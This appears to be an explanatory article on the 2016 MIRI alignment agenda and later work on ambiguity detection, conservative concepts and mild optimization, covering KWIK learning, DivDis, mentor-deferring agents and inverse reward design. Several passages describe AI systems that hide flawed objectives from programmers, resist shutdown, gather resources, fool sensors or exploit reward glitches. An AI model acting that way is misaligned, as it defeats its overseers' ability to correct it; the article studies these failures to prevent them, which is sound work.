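# Conservative concepts, mild optimization and ambiguity detection as hedges against misspecified goals

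## What the 2016 agenda proposed and which errors it expected

Ambiguity detection, conservative concepts and mild optimization are proposals in artificial intelligence (AI) alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as their designers and operators intend. Much of the field tries to get a system's goal right, while these proposals serve as hedges by assuming that the goal will be wrong somewhere and looking for designs that limit the harm.

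The three hedges appeared together in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The agenda listed eight open problems, including how to build a fourth hedge that removes a system's incentives to gather resources or resist correction. MIRI promised about half of its research time to the new program when it announced the agenda in *New paper* (2016), but later stopped the work.

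The agenda concerns machine learning, in which a program finds its own rules from examples or by trial and error. Taylor explained the agenda's assumptions in a talk that appeared as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. She assumed that advanced AI would resemble a more powerful version of existing machine learning and would probably arrive within a couple of decades. She also assumed that it would be good to build systems for fairly specific tasks, such as curing cancer or building a million houses, before attempting any that learn human values and act on them broadly. Taylor was not confident that all of these assumptions were true, but she thought them plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives.

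### Objective functions and what designers want

An objective function is the formal statement of what designers train or tell a system to achieve. It gives each outcome a number, and the system searches for actions that make the number high. For instance, a program learning a video game may have the score on the screen as its objective. Designers choose the score because high scores normally come from good play. But if the program finds a glitch that yields a very high score, as Taylor and colleagues point out, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game that interested its programmers. A weaker program might have missed the glitch and kept playing properly. A misspecified goal is an objective function that, like the score here, differs in some cases from what the designers want.

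Taylor and colleagues open with an example in which a team asks an advanced system for plans to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team might approve a plan to rent computing power and search efficiently through possible remedies. It might reject a plan to multiply robotic laboratories that would run experiments very fast but do great damage to the biosphere. If the objective function measures only how soon a cure arrives, and the laboratories are faster, the laboratory plan scores higher because the function does not penalize the damage. The team meant something closer to "find a cure without doing anything drastic", but naive attempts to formalize this usually yield functions that reward some other unintended behavior.

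Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had already described the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He warned that a system optimizing over *n* variables, with an objective that depends on only *k* of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, with very bad results if people care about one of them. This happens because the variables are connected in the world even if the objective ignores it. Let *L* be the number of laboratories, *S(L)* the score for a quick cure, and *H(L)* the harm to the biosphere on the same scale. If every extra laboratory brings the cure forward by even a minute, *S(L)* keeps rising, and a system that maximizes it builds as many laboratories as it physically can. The designers would have preferred the *L* that maximizes *S(L) − H(L)*, which may be quite small.

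Russell qualified his claim with the word "often". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an essay on his remark, questions whether the claim is obvious when an objective only requires variables to take certain plausible values. The claim is stronger for goals such as "as soon as possible", where the goal is itself an extreme.

Incomplete objectives also cause problems in much weaker machines. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) describes self-driving cars that stall in the streets of San Francisco because their programmers told them to avoid contact with moving objects, which may include plastic bags in the wind.

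A system able to cure a disease might well be able to work out what its designers meant, but MIRI's earlier agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), argues that this would not be enough. People do not give up contraceptives when they learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction. Similarly, a system could understand the intention behind its goal without pursuing it, so designers have to build in that pursuit deliberately.

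### Value specification and error tolerance

Taylor and colleagues adopted Soares and Fallenstein's distinction between two kinds of research. *Value specification* means stating the right goal in a form that a machine can pursue. Soares and Fallenstein thought it implausible that anyone could write out the operators' intentions in full, even for simple tasks, and expected that machines would have to learn them from data. *Error tolerance* means designing systems so that people can survive and correct mistakes made in building them, including a wrong goal. For the Parkinson's system, the first task is to get the biosphere, and everything else that matters, into the objective, and the second is to make sure people can survive and correct the error when something turns out to be missing.

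A flaw in ordinary software is not very alarming, because programmers can switch the program off and change its code. Soares and Fallenstein doubted that this would stay so easy. A highly capable system could acquire new hardware, alter its own software or create other agents to act for it. Most goals give it some reason to do so, because it will not achieve its present goal if someone shuts it down or reprograms it. For the same reason, a system with a flawed objective has an incentive to hide the flaw from the programmers who would repair it.

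Research on value specification and research on error tolerance overlap. Taylor and colleagues remark that people want protection from programmers' errors, so error tolerance is itself one of the values a designer would hope to specify. Soares and Fallenstein put ambiguity detection under value specification, because a system that notices gaps in its training data can ask about them and learn the goal better. In 2016 MIRI put it under error tolerance, which also fits because pausing for the operator's answer prevents mistakes.

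### The eight problems and the four hedges

The eight problems, in the agenda's order, are these:

1. **Inductive ambiguity identification:** getting a learning system to notice and report cases that its training data leave unsettled.
2. **Robust human imitation:** getting a system to imitate people who are doing complex and difficult work.
3. **Informed oversight:** training a system to act in ways that a human overseer can judge accurately.
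4. **Generalizable environmental goals:** defining goals by the state of the world instead of by the readings of a system's sensors.
5. **Conservative concepts:** teaching a system categories that leave out highly unusual examples.
6. **Impact measures:** penalizing a system for side effects.
7. **Mild optimization:** having a system stop once it has achieved its goal well enough.
8. **Averting instrumental incentives:** removing a system's reasons to deceive its operators, compete for resources and do other things that help with almost any goal.

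Ambiguity identification, conservative concepts, mild optimization and averting instrumental incentives are the hedges. They keep the designers' objective but limit what a system does with it, in case the objective is wrong. Work on environmental goals tries to state a better objective. Human imitation replaces the objective with, roughly, "do what a trusted person would do", and informed oversight improves the human judgments on which a system trains. MIRI used a broader category in its announcement, where it counted every item except environmental goals as error tolerance.

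Impact measures also guard against a wrong objective, but by adding a penalty to it. If designers ask for a house, the penalty should discourage the system from stripping materials from the neighbors' houses, even if the designers did not foresee that it might. Defining "impact" is difficult. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains that penalizing every departure from the world's initial state fails because the system would then resist changes that come from nature or from other people. A more careful version compares the world expected under the system's plan with the world expected if the system did nothing, and increases the penalty with the distance between them. But this penalizes good consequences too. Taylor and colleagues observe that a system could build its operator a house and then lower its penalty by keeping the operator out of it. They suggest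 exempting effects that follow causally from achieving the goal, though some of those are also unwanted, such as the later collapse of a badly designed house. Because designers can also get the impact penalty wrong, MIRI (2016), in an advance notice of the agenda, offered mild optimization as a backstop.

Ambiguity detection and conservative concepts both deal with unfamiliar cases. MIRI illustrated the difference with a cooking robot in a house with a cat and too little food in the fridge. With ambiguity detection, the robot recognizes that its training hasn't settled whether cats are food, so it stops to ask. With a conservative concept of food, it treats the cat as not food and continues, because recognizing too few foods does less harm than recognizing too many.

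Mild optimization and the removal of instrumental incentives are also easy to confuse. In her talk, Taylor imagined a robot whose plan for making a sandwich has a 99.9% chance of success. Part of the remaining risk is that a person may switch the robot off, so preventing this might raise the chance to 99.9999%. A mild optimizer would stop searching at 99.9%, whereas a robot without the instrumental incentive would gain nothing from preventing the shutdown, however hard it searched. MIRI kept the two problems separate because it might be possible to eliminate some of these incentives completely before anyone had a working impact measure or form of mild optimization.

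The examples below follow cases that Taylor and colleagues describe.

| Hedge | Error it protects against | Stage at which it acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity detection | Several rules fit the training data, and the system follows the wrong one | Learning the goal | A classifier has seen Soviet tanks only in sunshine and US tanks only under cloud; it asks about a US tank in sunshine |
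| Conservative concepts | The learned category admits strange cases that nobody wanted | Drawing the goal's boundary | A system asked for screwdrivers makes ordinary ones, although tiny ones would be cheaper |
| Mild optimization | The search for the best possible score ends in an extreme plan | Choosing an action | A system asked for 1,000 paperclips does not spend every available resource on making sure of the count |
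| Averting instrumental incentives | The system protects a faulty goal or gathers resources for it | Shaping incentives | A system with a flawed objective function has no reason to hide the flaw from its programmers |

### Relation to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016, the month before MIRI announced its agenda, Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published their own list of problems. They sorted its five problems by cause. Designers may write the wrong objective function, so that the system causes side effects or finds a trick that earns a high score but defeats the purpose ("reward hacking"). They may have the right objective, but checking it takes too many resources to do often. Or the learning process may go wrong, when a system tries something dangerous while exploring or meets conditions unlike those of its training. The running example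 is an office-cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase to finish sooner or disable its own vision so that it finds no messes.

MIRI's agenda overlaps with *Concrete Problems*, and Paul Christiano, a co-author of that paper, was an early source of many of the ideas in MIRI's agenda. Taylor and colleagues regard ambiguity detection as the same technical challenge as coping with unfamiliar conditions, and impact measures correspond to the problem of side effects. The other three hedges have no counterpart in MIRI's chart comparing the two agendas, although *Concrete Problems* briefly mentions the problem of an agent that blocks its own shutdown.

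A difference in taste explains part of this. Amodei and colleagues wanted problems that were ready for experiments on the systems of the time, and thought that talk of superintelligent agents could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Taylor and colleagues looked for broader and less explored topics, with much more capable machines in mind.

### The standard for a solution

Taylor and colleagues required that a solution to any of the eight problems still work in systems far more capable than those of 2016. They considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on a system not knowing a fact it could discover, or being unable to come up with a particular strategy.

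Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that is meant to put food in a room. Its designers check the result with a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button, but the system might fool all three with an object that looks like a sandwich and has the right weight. The designers can add sensors that are harder to fool, but this works only until the system can fool those too. Following Christiano, Taylor and colleagues worry more broadly that if safety techniques do not keep up with capability, a large gap will open between what people can do safely with machine learning and what they can do efficiently with it.

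Taylor and colleagues also wanted stronger guarantees than machine learning usually provides, namely that a system makes no significant mistakes at all after a certain period. A method that is right 95% of the time is insufficient where a single error could be catastrophic. They also rejected solutions that work in theory but are too resource-intensive to use in practice. In the talk that MIRI published, Taylor said that a safe system should ideally not need much more computing power than its competitors.

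## Detecting ambiguity by answering only when all plausible rules agree

Taylor and colleagues pointed to an existing theory, KWIK learning, that offers the kind of strict guarantee they wanted. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) described a learner that must either answer accurately or output "I don't know", which it may do only a limited number of times. This suits ambiguity detection because the learner can ask the operator when the rules that fit the training data disagree.

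Li and colleagues came to the idea through programs that learn by trial and error. In their example, a program repeatedly crosses a network of paths, looking for the route with the lowest cost. The cost of each step is a weighted sum of three features that the program can observe, but it has to learn the weights. It starts with the middle route, which costs 13, and fits the simplest weights that match that cost. These weights put the other two routes at 14, so the program keeps taking the middle route forever without discovering that the top one costs 12. A program that tracked which costs its data determined would work out that the bottom route must be worse than the middle one, but that the cost of the top route was still unknown. It would therefore try the top route on its second trip.

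### The KWIK procedure

The learner starts with a set of candidate rules. Li and colleagues assume that the correct rule is somewhere in this set, an assumption called realizability. In the simplest version the set is finite and the labels contain no errors. The learner then works as follows:

1. Keep every rule that fits all the labels received so far.
2. When a new case arrives, compute the answer that each remaining rule gives.
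3. If the answers are all the same, output that answer.
4. If they differ, output "I don't know" and receive the correct label.
5. Discard every rule that disagrees with the label, and go on to the next case.

A learner that starts with *N* rules can output "I don't know" at most *N* − 1 times. It does so only when at least two of the remaining rules disagree, and they cannot both match the label, so each such label removes at least one rule. The correct rule matches every label and is never removed, so after *N* − 1 removals it is the only one left and no disagreement is possible. Every answer the learner gives is right, because it answers only when all the remaining rules agree, and the correct rule is among them.

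Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. The owner wants to predict whether a given group will fight, but does not know who those two are. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups, and an owner who memorized results might have to ask about each. But there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the KWIK procedure needs at most 89 labels.

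Noisy labels make this slower, since one label can no longer refute a rule. In the general definition, with probability at least 1 − δ, every answer the learner gives during the whole run must be within ε of the truth. Li and colleagues show that a learner estimating how often a biased coin lands heads can meet this standard while outputting "I don't know" at most (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ) times. If ε and δ are both 0.05, that is about 738 flips to estimate a single probability.

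### The tank parable

Taylor and colleagues explain ambiguity with what they call a parable, taken from Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992). The US Army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does so well on so little data that the researchers become suspicious. They find that every Soviet tank in the training pictures stood in sunshine and every US tank under cloud, and that the network has learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Something similar apparently happened to the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, who told Taylor and colleagues about a classifier for bugs on microscope slides. His laboratory had made the slides for different bugs on different days, and the classifier told the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

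Suppose a KWIK learner receives the tank pictures and considers only two features, the type of tank and the weather. There are 16 ways to label the four combinations of these features "US" or "Soviet", and four of the 16 fit the training data.

| Rule for the label "US" | Soviet tank, sun (training) | US tank, cloud (training) | US tank, sun | Soviet tank, cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank type: the tank is American | Soviet | US | US | Soviet |
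| Brightness: the sky is cloudy | Soviet | US | Soviet | US |
| Both: American tank and cloudy sky | Soviet | US | Soviet | Soviet |
| Either: American tank or cloudy sky | Soviet | US | US | US |

If the next picture shows another Soviet tank in sunshine, all four rules agree and the learner answers. The rules disagree about a US tank in sunshine, so the learner asks for its label. The label "US" removes the brightness rule and the rule that requires both features. The remaining two rules disagree about a Soviet tank under cloud, so the learner asks again, and the label "Soviet" leaves only the tank-type rule. The learner asked two questions, one fewer than the limit of three, because the first label removed two rules at once.

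Real pictures have far more than two features, and the number of questions a learner must ask can grow very quickly with the number of features. Li and colleagues consider rules of the form "yes if features A, B and C are all present", where the relevant features are drawn from *n* possible ones. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can guess "no" whenever it is unsure, and will be wrong at most *n* + 1 times. A KWIK learner is not allowed to guess, and may need on the order of 2^(*n*/2) labels. With 40 features, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the KWIK learner may have to ask about a million questions. When Taylor and colleagues wrote, efficient KWIK methods existed only for simple sets of rules, such as short lists or linear rules with few dimensions, and extending them to neural networks was an open problem.

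### The alternatives in the agenda

Taylor and colleagues also considered Bayesian classifiers, which keep a probability distribution over the possible rules instead of a list of the rules that fit the data. If such a classifier has a variable for how much the light matters, the tank pictures don't determine its value, so the classifier is unsure about a US tank in sunshine without any special procedure. It is difficult to include the right variables and to update the distribution with a reasonable amount of computation.

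In active learning, the learner chooses which examples a person should label. It could search unlabeled photographs for a US tank in sunshine and ask for its label, to settle which rule is right before anyone relied on its answers. But the most ambiguous questions are not always useful. *Reliable prediction*, an online essay, warns that the learner may ask "weird" questions, and suggests drawing them from a realistic model of those that come up. Taylor and colleagues worried more about the assumptions behind active learning's guarantees, which usually require either a very simple set of rules or test cases that come independently from a distribution available during training. The second condition fails if the Soviets hear about the classifier and disguise their tanks, as it does when spammers reword their messages to get past a filter. KWIK learning handles such changes better because Li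 and colleagues allow an adversary to choose every case.

Conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out in 2005, outputs a set of plausible labels. The set contains the true label at a chosen rate, such as 95%, if the cases are exchangeable, meaning roughly that their order carries no information. An ambiguous picture would usually get both labels, which alerts the operator. But at 95% coverage, about 500 of 10,000 sets could still omit the true label, and these misses could fall mostly on the strange cases. This error rate does not meet the standard Taylor and colleagues set.

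*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) removes the assumption about order but still allows misses. An adversary may choose the cases, and the learner obtains labels by asking for them at a limited rate. The best strategy is to ask with the same probability in every round. Asking more often about cases that look difficult may help in practice, but it does not improve the worst case. KWIK's more selective questions are effective because realizability ensures that each one eliminates a wrong rule and never the right one.

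Taylor and colleagues point out that useful guarantees for KWIK learning depend on realizability, which is a strong assumption. They cite Khani and Rinard's 2016 work on unanimous prediction, which also answers only when the candidates agree, as having the same limitation. They also mention a proposal by Paul Christiano that does not use separate rules. The system would instead keep one joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions, so it would be uncertain about answers but never about which rule was correct. It might be enough for this distribution to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it is a mixture with one good component. Reasoning with the full distribution would be intractable, so the proposal would also need good approximations.

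### When the correct rule is missing

The tank learner can give a wrong answer without detecting it if the right rule is not on its list. Suppose the operators want to label captured tanks by the army that now uses them, so that a Soviet-built tank in American hands counts as "US". In sunshine, all four rules label it "Soviet", so the learner gives that answer without asking. Since it receives labels only when it asks, it does not find out that it was wrong.

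Li and colleagues' procedure checks for this problem by testing whether any rule fits the labels. If none does, the correct one was never in the set. But with two possible labels, this check can never detect the problem once the learner is running. The learner asks for a label only when the remaining rules disagree, so at least one of them will fit whichever label comes back. A learner whose list lacks the correct rule may therefore ask for a few labels, settle on a wrong rule and answer everything from then on.

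Li and colleagues left open the case where the correct rule is not among the learner's candidates. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, addressed it with a definition that requires the learner's best rule to be only approximately right. They showed that an efficient learner of this kind still yields an efficient trial-and-error system, but also found that learning can become substantially slower, even on simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels needed may be exponential in the number of dimensions even when the rules are linear. If it doubled with each dimension, 20 dimensions would take about a million labels, too many for a system meant to ask a person only when necessary.

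### Pessimism and deference to a mentor

One response is to make the set of rules so large that the truth is almost certainly in it. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, did this for an idealized agent that acts and receives rewards. Its rules are world-models, which predict what the agent will observe and what reward it will get after each action. The set can be infinite, as long as its members can be listed one by one, and it could include every probabilistic world that a computer program can describe in a certain technical sense. They still assume that the true world is in the set, but the assumption is fairly harmless when the set is this large.

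With so many models, the agent cannot wait until they all agree. Instead, it weights each model by its probability given the evidence and takes the most probable ones until they cover a fixed share β of the total weight, say 95%. It then chooses the plan whose worst-case expected reward across these models is highest. Because such an agent would rarely try anything new, Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights. If the mentor would do better in that world than the pessimistic plan by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor act. It also defers when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

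Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. Their main safety theorem concerns an event *E* that has never happened. With probability approaching 1 as β approaches 1, the agent will never be the first to cause *E*. The designers do not have to describe *E* or even think of it, provided that the computation needed to detect it is not too complex for the agent's class of models.

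The proof relies on one particular world-model, which matches the real world exactly until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before *E* happens, no evidence can favor the true model over this one. If β is high enough, this model stays in the set that the agent consults, and any plan that leads immediately to *E* has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will choose something else or call the mentor.

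The required β depends on the weight *w* that the agent initially gives to this gloomy model, since the probability of failure is at most (1 − β)/*w*. If *w* is one in a million, guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 1% requires a β of at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long initial period under the mentor's control could make the relevant weights much larger. Even so, no one could build the agent as it stands, because its calculations are intractable except with very simple sets of models. The results about reward and deference also hold only in the limit, with no estimate of how long it takes to get there.

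The theorem also doesn't protect against a mentor who causes the catastrophe. Pessimism doesn't turn the agent into a copy of the mentor, either. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

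In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) wanted guarantees that did not depend on weighing every possible world. In their model, an agent faces *T* inputs in turn. For each input, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action or at least the action the mentor would take. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's overall chance of avoiding it. Regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only by asking. They want both the regret and the share of inputs on which the agent asks to approach zero as *T* grows.

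They replace agreement among rules with a measure of distance. They assume local generalization, meaning that advice for one input is nearly as good for a similar one. For inputs *x* and *x′*, following the mentor's advice for *x′* when facing *x* changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant *L* times the distance between *x* and *x′*.

This is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks about a vanishing share of inputs is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor would never cause one. They divide the range of inputs into many small sections and make the safe action in each independent of the others. The agent has to guess in every section it has not asked about, and the small risks from wrong guesses add up. With a million inputs, 10,000 sections, *L* = 1 and 100 questions, the agent's chance of avoiding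 catastrophe is less than one in 200,000.

The situation improves if the mentor's policy belongs to a known set that is not too flexible. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the set can produce every possible combination of two actions. If this is finite and the inputs are not too concentrated, both the regret and the rate of asking go to zero. The same holds when an adversary chooses the inputs freely, provided that a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, is finite. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm that gives more weight to policies that have predicted the mentor well. It occasionally asks the mentor at random, and it always asks when the mentor has not recommended the proposed action on a similar input.

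Unlike a KWIK learner, this agent makes mistakes. The learning algorithm keeps them few, and the rule about precedents keeps the harm from each one small. Plaut and colleagues show that some assumption of this sort is necessary. If any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, the agent would have to make no mistakes, which is impossible in general even with a finite VC dimension and well-spread inputs.

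The guarantee weakens quickly as inputs gain dimensions. For *T* inputs with *n* dimensions each, the number of questions grows as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million inputs, this gives 100,000 questions in one dimension and about 720,000 in ten. Images and language would have many more dimensions.

An agent could meet this standard of safety without doing anything useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under similar assumptions, an agent can also earn high rewards where actions have permanent effects and nobody can reset the world. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and its rate of asking for help goes to zero. Earlier results of this kind, such as Vanessa Kosoy's in 2019, required a finite number of situations, so that an agent with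 enough time could ask about every one.

Plaut and colleagues also use a stricter comparison with the mentor than Cohen and Hutter do. Cohen and Hutter compare the agent with a mentor who takes over from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent caught in an inescapable trap can still match the mentor. Plaut and colleagues start both at the same point and let each follow its own path, so falling into the trap counts against the agent.

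This approach still assumes realizability, but only for the mentor's policy, which must be among the policies the agent considers. The agent no longer needs a correct model of the world. Local generalization also brings back some of the original difficulty. If the measure of distance mostly reflects brightness, a US tank in sunshine is very close to the Soviet tanks in the training pictures, and the agent will label it "Soviet" without asking. Plaut and colleagues respond to a similar worry about the size of spots on X-rays by saying that a good encoding would place cases far apart if their risks differ sharply. The agent only needs a way to tell how far a new input is from earlier ones, not the encoding itself. But someone still has to supply a measure that captures the differences that matter, which is close to what the tank classifier lacked.

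Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studied an agent that has no mentor to ask and can either follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of zero. Acting gives a reward of at most 1, but losses can be arbitrarily large. Acting on similar inputs gives similar rewards. The policy works well on familiar inputs, and a new input is more unfamiliar the farther it is from them. Abstaining is safe, but the agent doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted.

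Liaw and Plaut show that an agent that always acts on its first input, as standard algorithms do, can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. Caution cannot help if every input is far from the familiar ones. Acting might then give a reward of 1 each time or cause a disaster, and the agent can find out which only by acting. Between these extremes, their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar inputs, and stops acting wherever it has evidence of harm. If the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, its average shortfall from the best possible choices goes to zero. As with the mentor, the bound gets exponentially worse with the number of dimensions. The result also requires a harmless way of doing nothing, which a surgical robot may not have mid-operation.

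## Detecting ambiguity in neural networks and language models

A neural network usually learns a single rule, so it has no other plausible rules to compare its answer with. Training adjusts the network's weights until its answers match the labels, even if very different weights would have matched them equally well. A network that has learned to tell tanks apart by brightness does not also store the rule based on tank type. It will probably label a US tank in sunshine "Soviet" with high confidence, since, as Taylor and colleagues remark, neural networks are notoriously overconfident.

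Training tends to find simple rules. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, many of which also show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A network can score well on these X-rays by detecting the drain, but it will do worse on patients who have not been treated yet. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves, for a simplified problem, that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, favors such a shortcut.

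Requesting labels only where a network is least confident misses the cases it gets confidently wrong. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) uses a small simulation to explain why. Each case has two features, and the correct label depends only on whether the first is positive, but in the training data the two nearly always rise and fall together. Suppose the classifier learns to add them and answer "yes" if the sum is positive. If the first feature is −1 and the second is 4, the sum is 3, so the classifier confidently answers "yes" when the correct answer is "no". A learner that requests labels only for sums near zero will never request one for this case. Instead, it will request labels for cases that look uncertain but that the classifier mostly gets right.

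Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues suggest using records of where the data came from, such as the region where someone photographed a bird, to choose which pictures to label. Their method averages the network's uncertainty over all the pictures from each source, and asks for labels for pictures from the sources with the highest averages. This improved accuracy over standard active learning on the subgroup that the classifier handled worst. The method depends on the records reflecting a difference that matters. For instance, photographs from Portugal and Spain may show similar birds in similar settings, while those from Iceland do not.

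### Training several predictors to disagree

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, makes a network search for other rules that fit the labeled data. Their example is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels, trained on labeled pictures in which every cow is on grass and every camel is on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background both classify these pictures perfectly. DivDis also needs unlabeled pictures from the setting where people will use the classifier, some of which should show cows on sand or camels on grass.

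The network has a shared body and several output layers, called heads, that each give their own answer. Every head has to fit the labeled pictures. On the unlabeled pictures, training pushes the heads' answers toward statistical independence, so that one head's answer doesn't help predict another's. Rewarding disagreement would not be enough, because two heads could both use the background and give opposite answers. Training for independence would penalize this, because each answer would be completely dependent on the other.

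DivDis then ranks the unlabeled pictures by how much the heads disagree, asks a person to label the top few, and keeps the head that gets the most right. A single label for a picture of a cow in the desert could be enough to choose between the heads. The KWIK procedure also asks for a label when the rules that fit the data disagree, but it assumes that its starting set contains the correct rule. The few heads in DivDis are only a sample of the rules that fit, and the correct one may not be among them.

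Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a benchmark of land birds and water birds, after removing every training picture in which the bird did not match the background. They measured each classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis with two heads reached 82.4%, while two networks trained in the ordinary way reached 34.8%. Using labels to pick the better of the two ordinary networks raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both relied on the background, whereas DivDis had produced a real alternative to select.

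The method needs very few labels. Lee and colleagues normally used 16, and found that four were enough to beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128. In another test, each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle, and the labeled data always paired zeros with cars and ones with trucks. When the pairing no longer held, earlier methods did no better than chance at recognizing the vehicle, while DivDis was right more than 75% of the time. One label was enough to identify the better head. DivDis also scored 90.4% at detecting tumors in tissue images from a hospital that had supplied none of the labeled data, compared with 86.7% for the best alternative.

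Other results were weaker. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, DivDis reached only 55.0% accuracy on the worst subgroup. A rival method reached 81.1% when tuned with subgroup labels but only 40.6% without them. In a harder test, each picture was a collage of four images, any of which could have determined the label. With four heads, the best accuracies for the four features were 99.4%, 75.1%, 66.1% and 53.4%. Guessing would give 50%, so if the designers had cared about the last feature, they would have had no head that did much better than chance. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) later found that DivDis and a similar method are highly sensitive to the network's architecture and how it was pretrained.

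DivDis is unlikely to make too many queries, because its designers fix the number in advance. The greater danger is that none of the heads learns the intended feature and they all agree on a wrong answer. This could happen if there are too few heads, or if the unlabeled pictures contain the same coincidence as the labeled ones. DivDis also resolves the ambiguity only once, before anyone uses the classifier. It then keeps a single head, which is no better than an ordinary network at detecting new ambiguities.

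Lee and colleagues do not cite MIRI's agenda. They came to the problem through research on why classifiers fail when conditions change.

### Concept extrapolation

A system that learns by trial and error can face the same ambiguity about its goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes systems that competently pursue an unintended goal in new situations, even though their designers specified the correct one. A standard test for this is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same rewards.

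Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary agent on 100,000 levels of the game *CoinRun* in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested it on new levels with the coin in random places. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the new levels, but a simple program that kept moving right collected it in 55.50%, so the agent was mostly picking up coins that happened to be on its way. In one level it went past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

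Their alternative, concept extrapolation, extends the categories that an agent learned in training to new situations. The agent first explored 50 of the new levels without reward. An algorithm compared the situations it encountered there with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at a typical high-scoring picture for each function and chose the coin. After further training on that function, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. In another version, the agent pursued the average of the two functions, without a person choosing between them, and collected the coin in 65.42% of levels.

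Pursuing both goals therefore added about six percentage points to the ordinary agent's result, and one yes-or-no answer from a person added about six more. The best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and the test involved one game with two obvious candidates for the goal. If both candidates had been wrong, the person would have had no correct goal to choose. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily study when it finds the right candidates. In a primer, *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), Franklin, Gorman and colleagues suggest applying the idea to agents that tamper with their own reward signal, a much harder case than CoinRun.

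The work of Armstrong and colleagues is closer to MIRI's than DivDis is. They cite the agenda in which Soares and Fallenstein had named the problem of identifying ambiguity, and they use the tank classifier as an example.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

DivDis and concept extrapolation both begin with examples, but a system can also begin with a reward function and treat it as evidence of what its designers want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only where there is dirt and grass, and doesn't think of lava. If the robot takes her reward function literally, it may later drive through lava. But she meant the function to produce good behavior only in the places she had in mind, so it is poor evidence of what she thinks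 about lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behavior that she really wants in the training environment. They describe each route by its features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses, and a reward function gives each feature a weight. Let φ be the average features of the robot's behavior in training when it follows the written function. The probability that the designer's true weights are *w* is then proportional to

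*P(w)* × exp(β *w*·φ) / *Z(w)*

*P(w)* is the probability of the weights *w* before the robot sees the written function, and *w*·φ is how good the robot's training behavior would be if those weights were correct. β measures how competent the designer is at writing reward functions. *Z(w)* sums the same exponential over every function she could have written, so that the inference does not favor weights that make everything look good.

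The training environment had no lava, so the lava feature is zero for every route the robot could have taken there. Changing the weight on lava changes neither *w*·φ nor *Z(w)*. The robot therefore can't learn anything about lava from the written function, whatever weight the function gives it.

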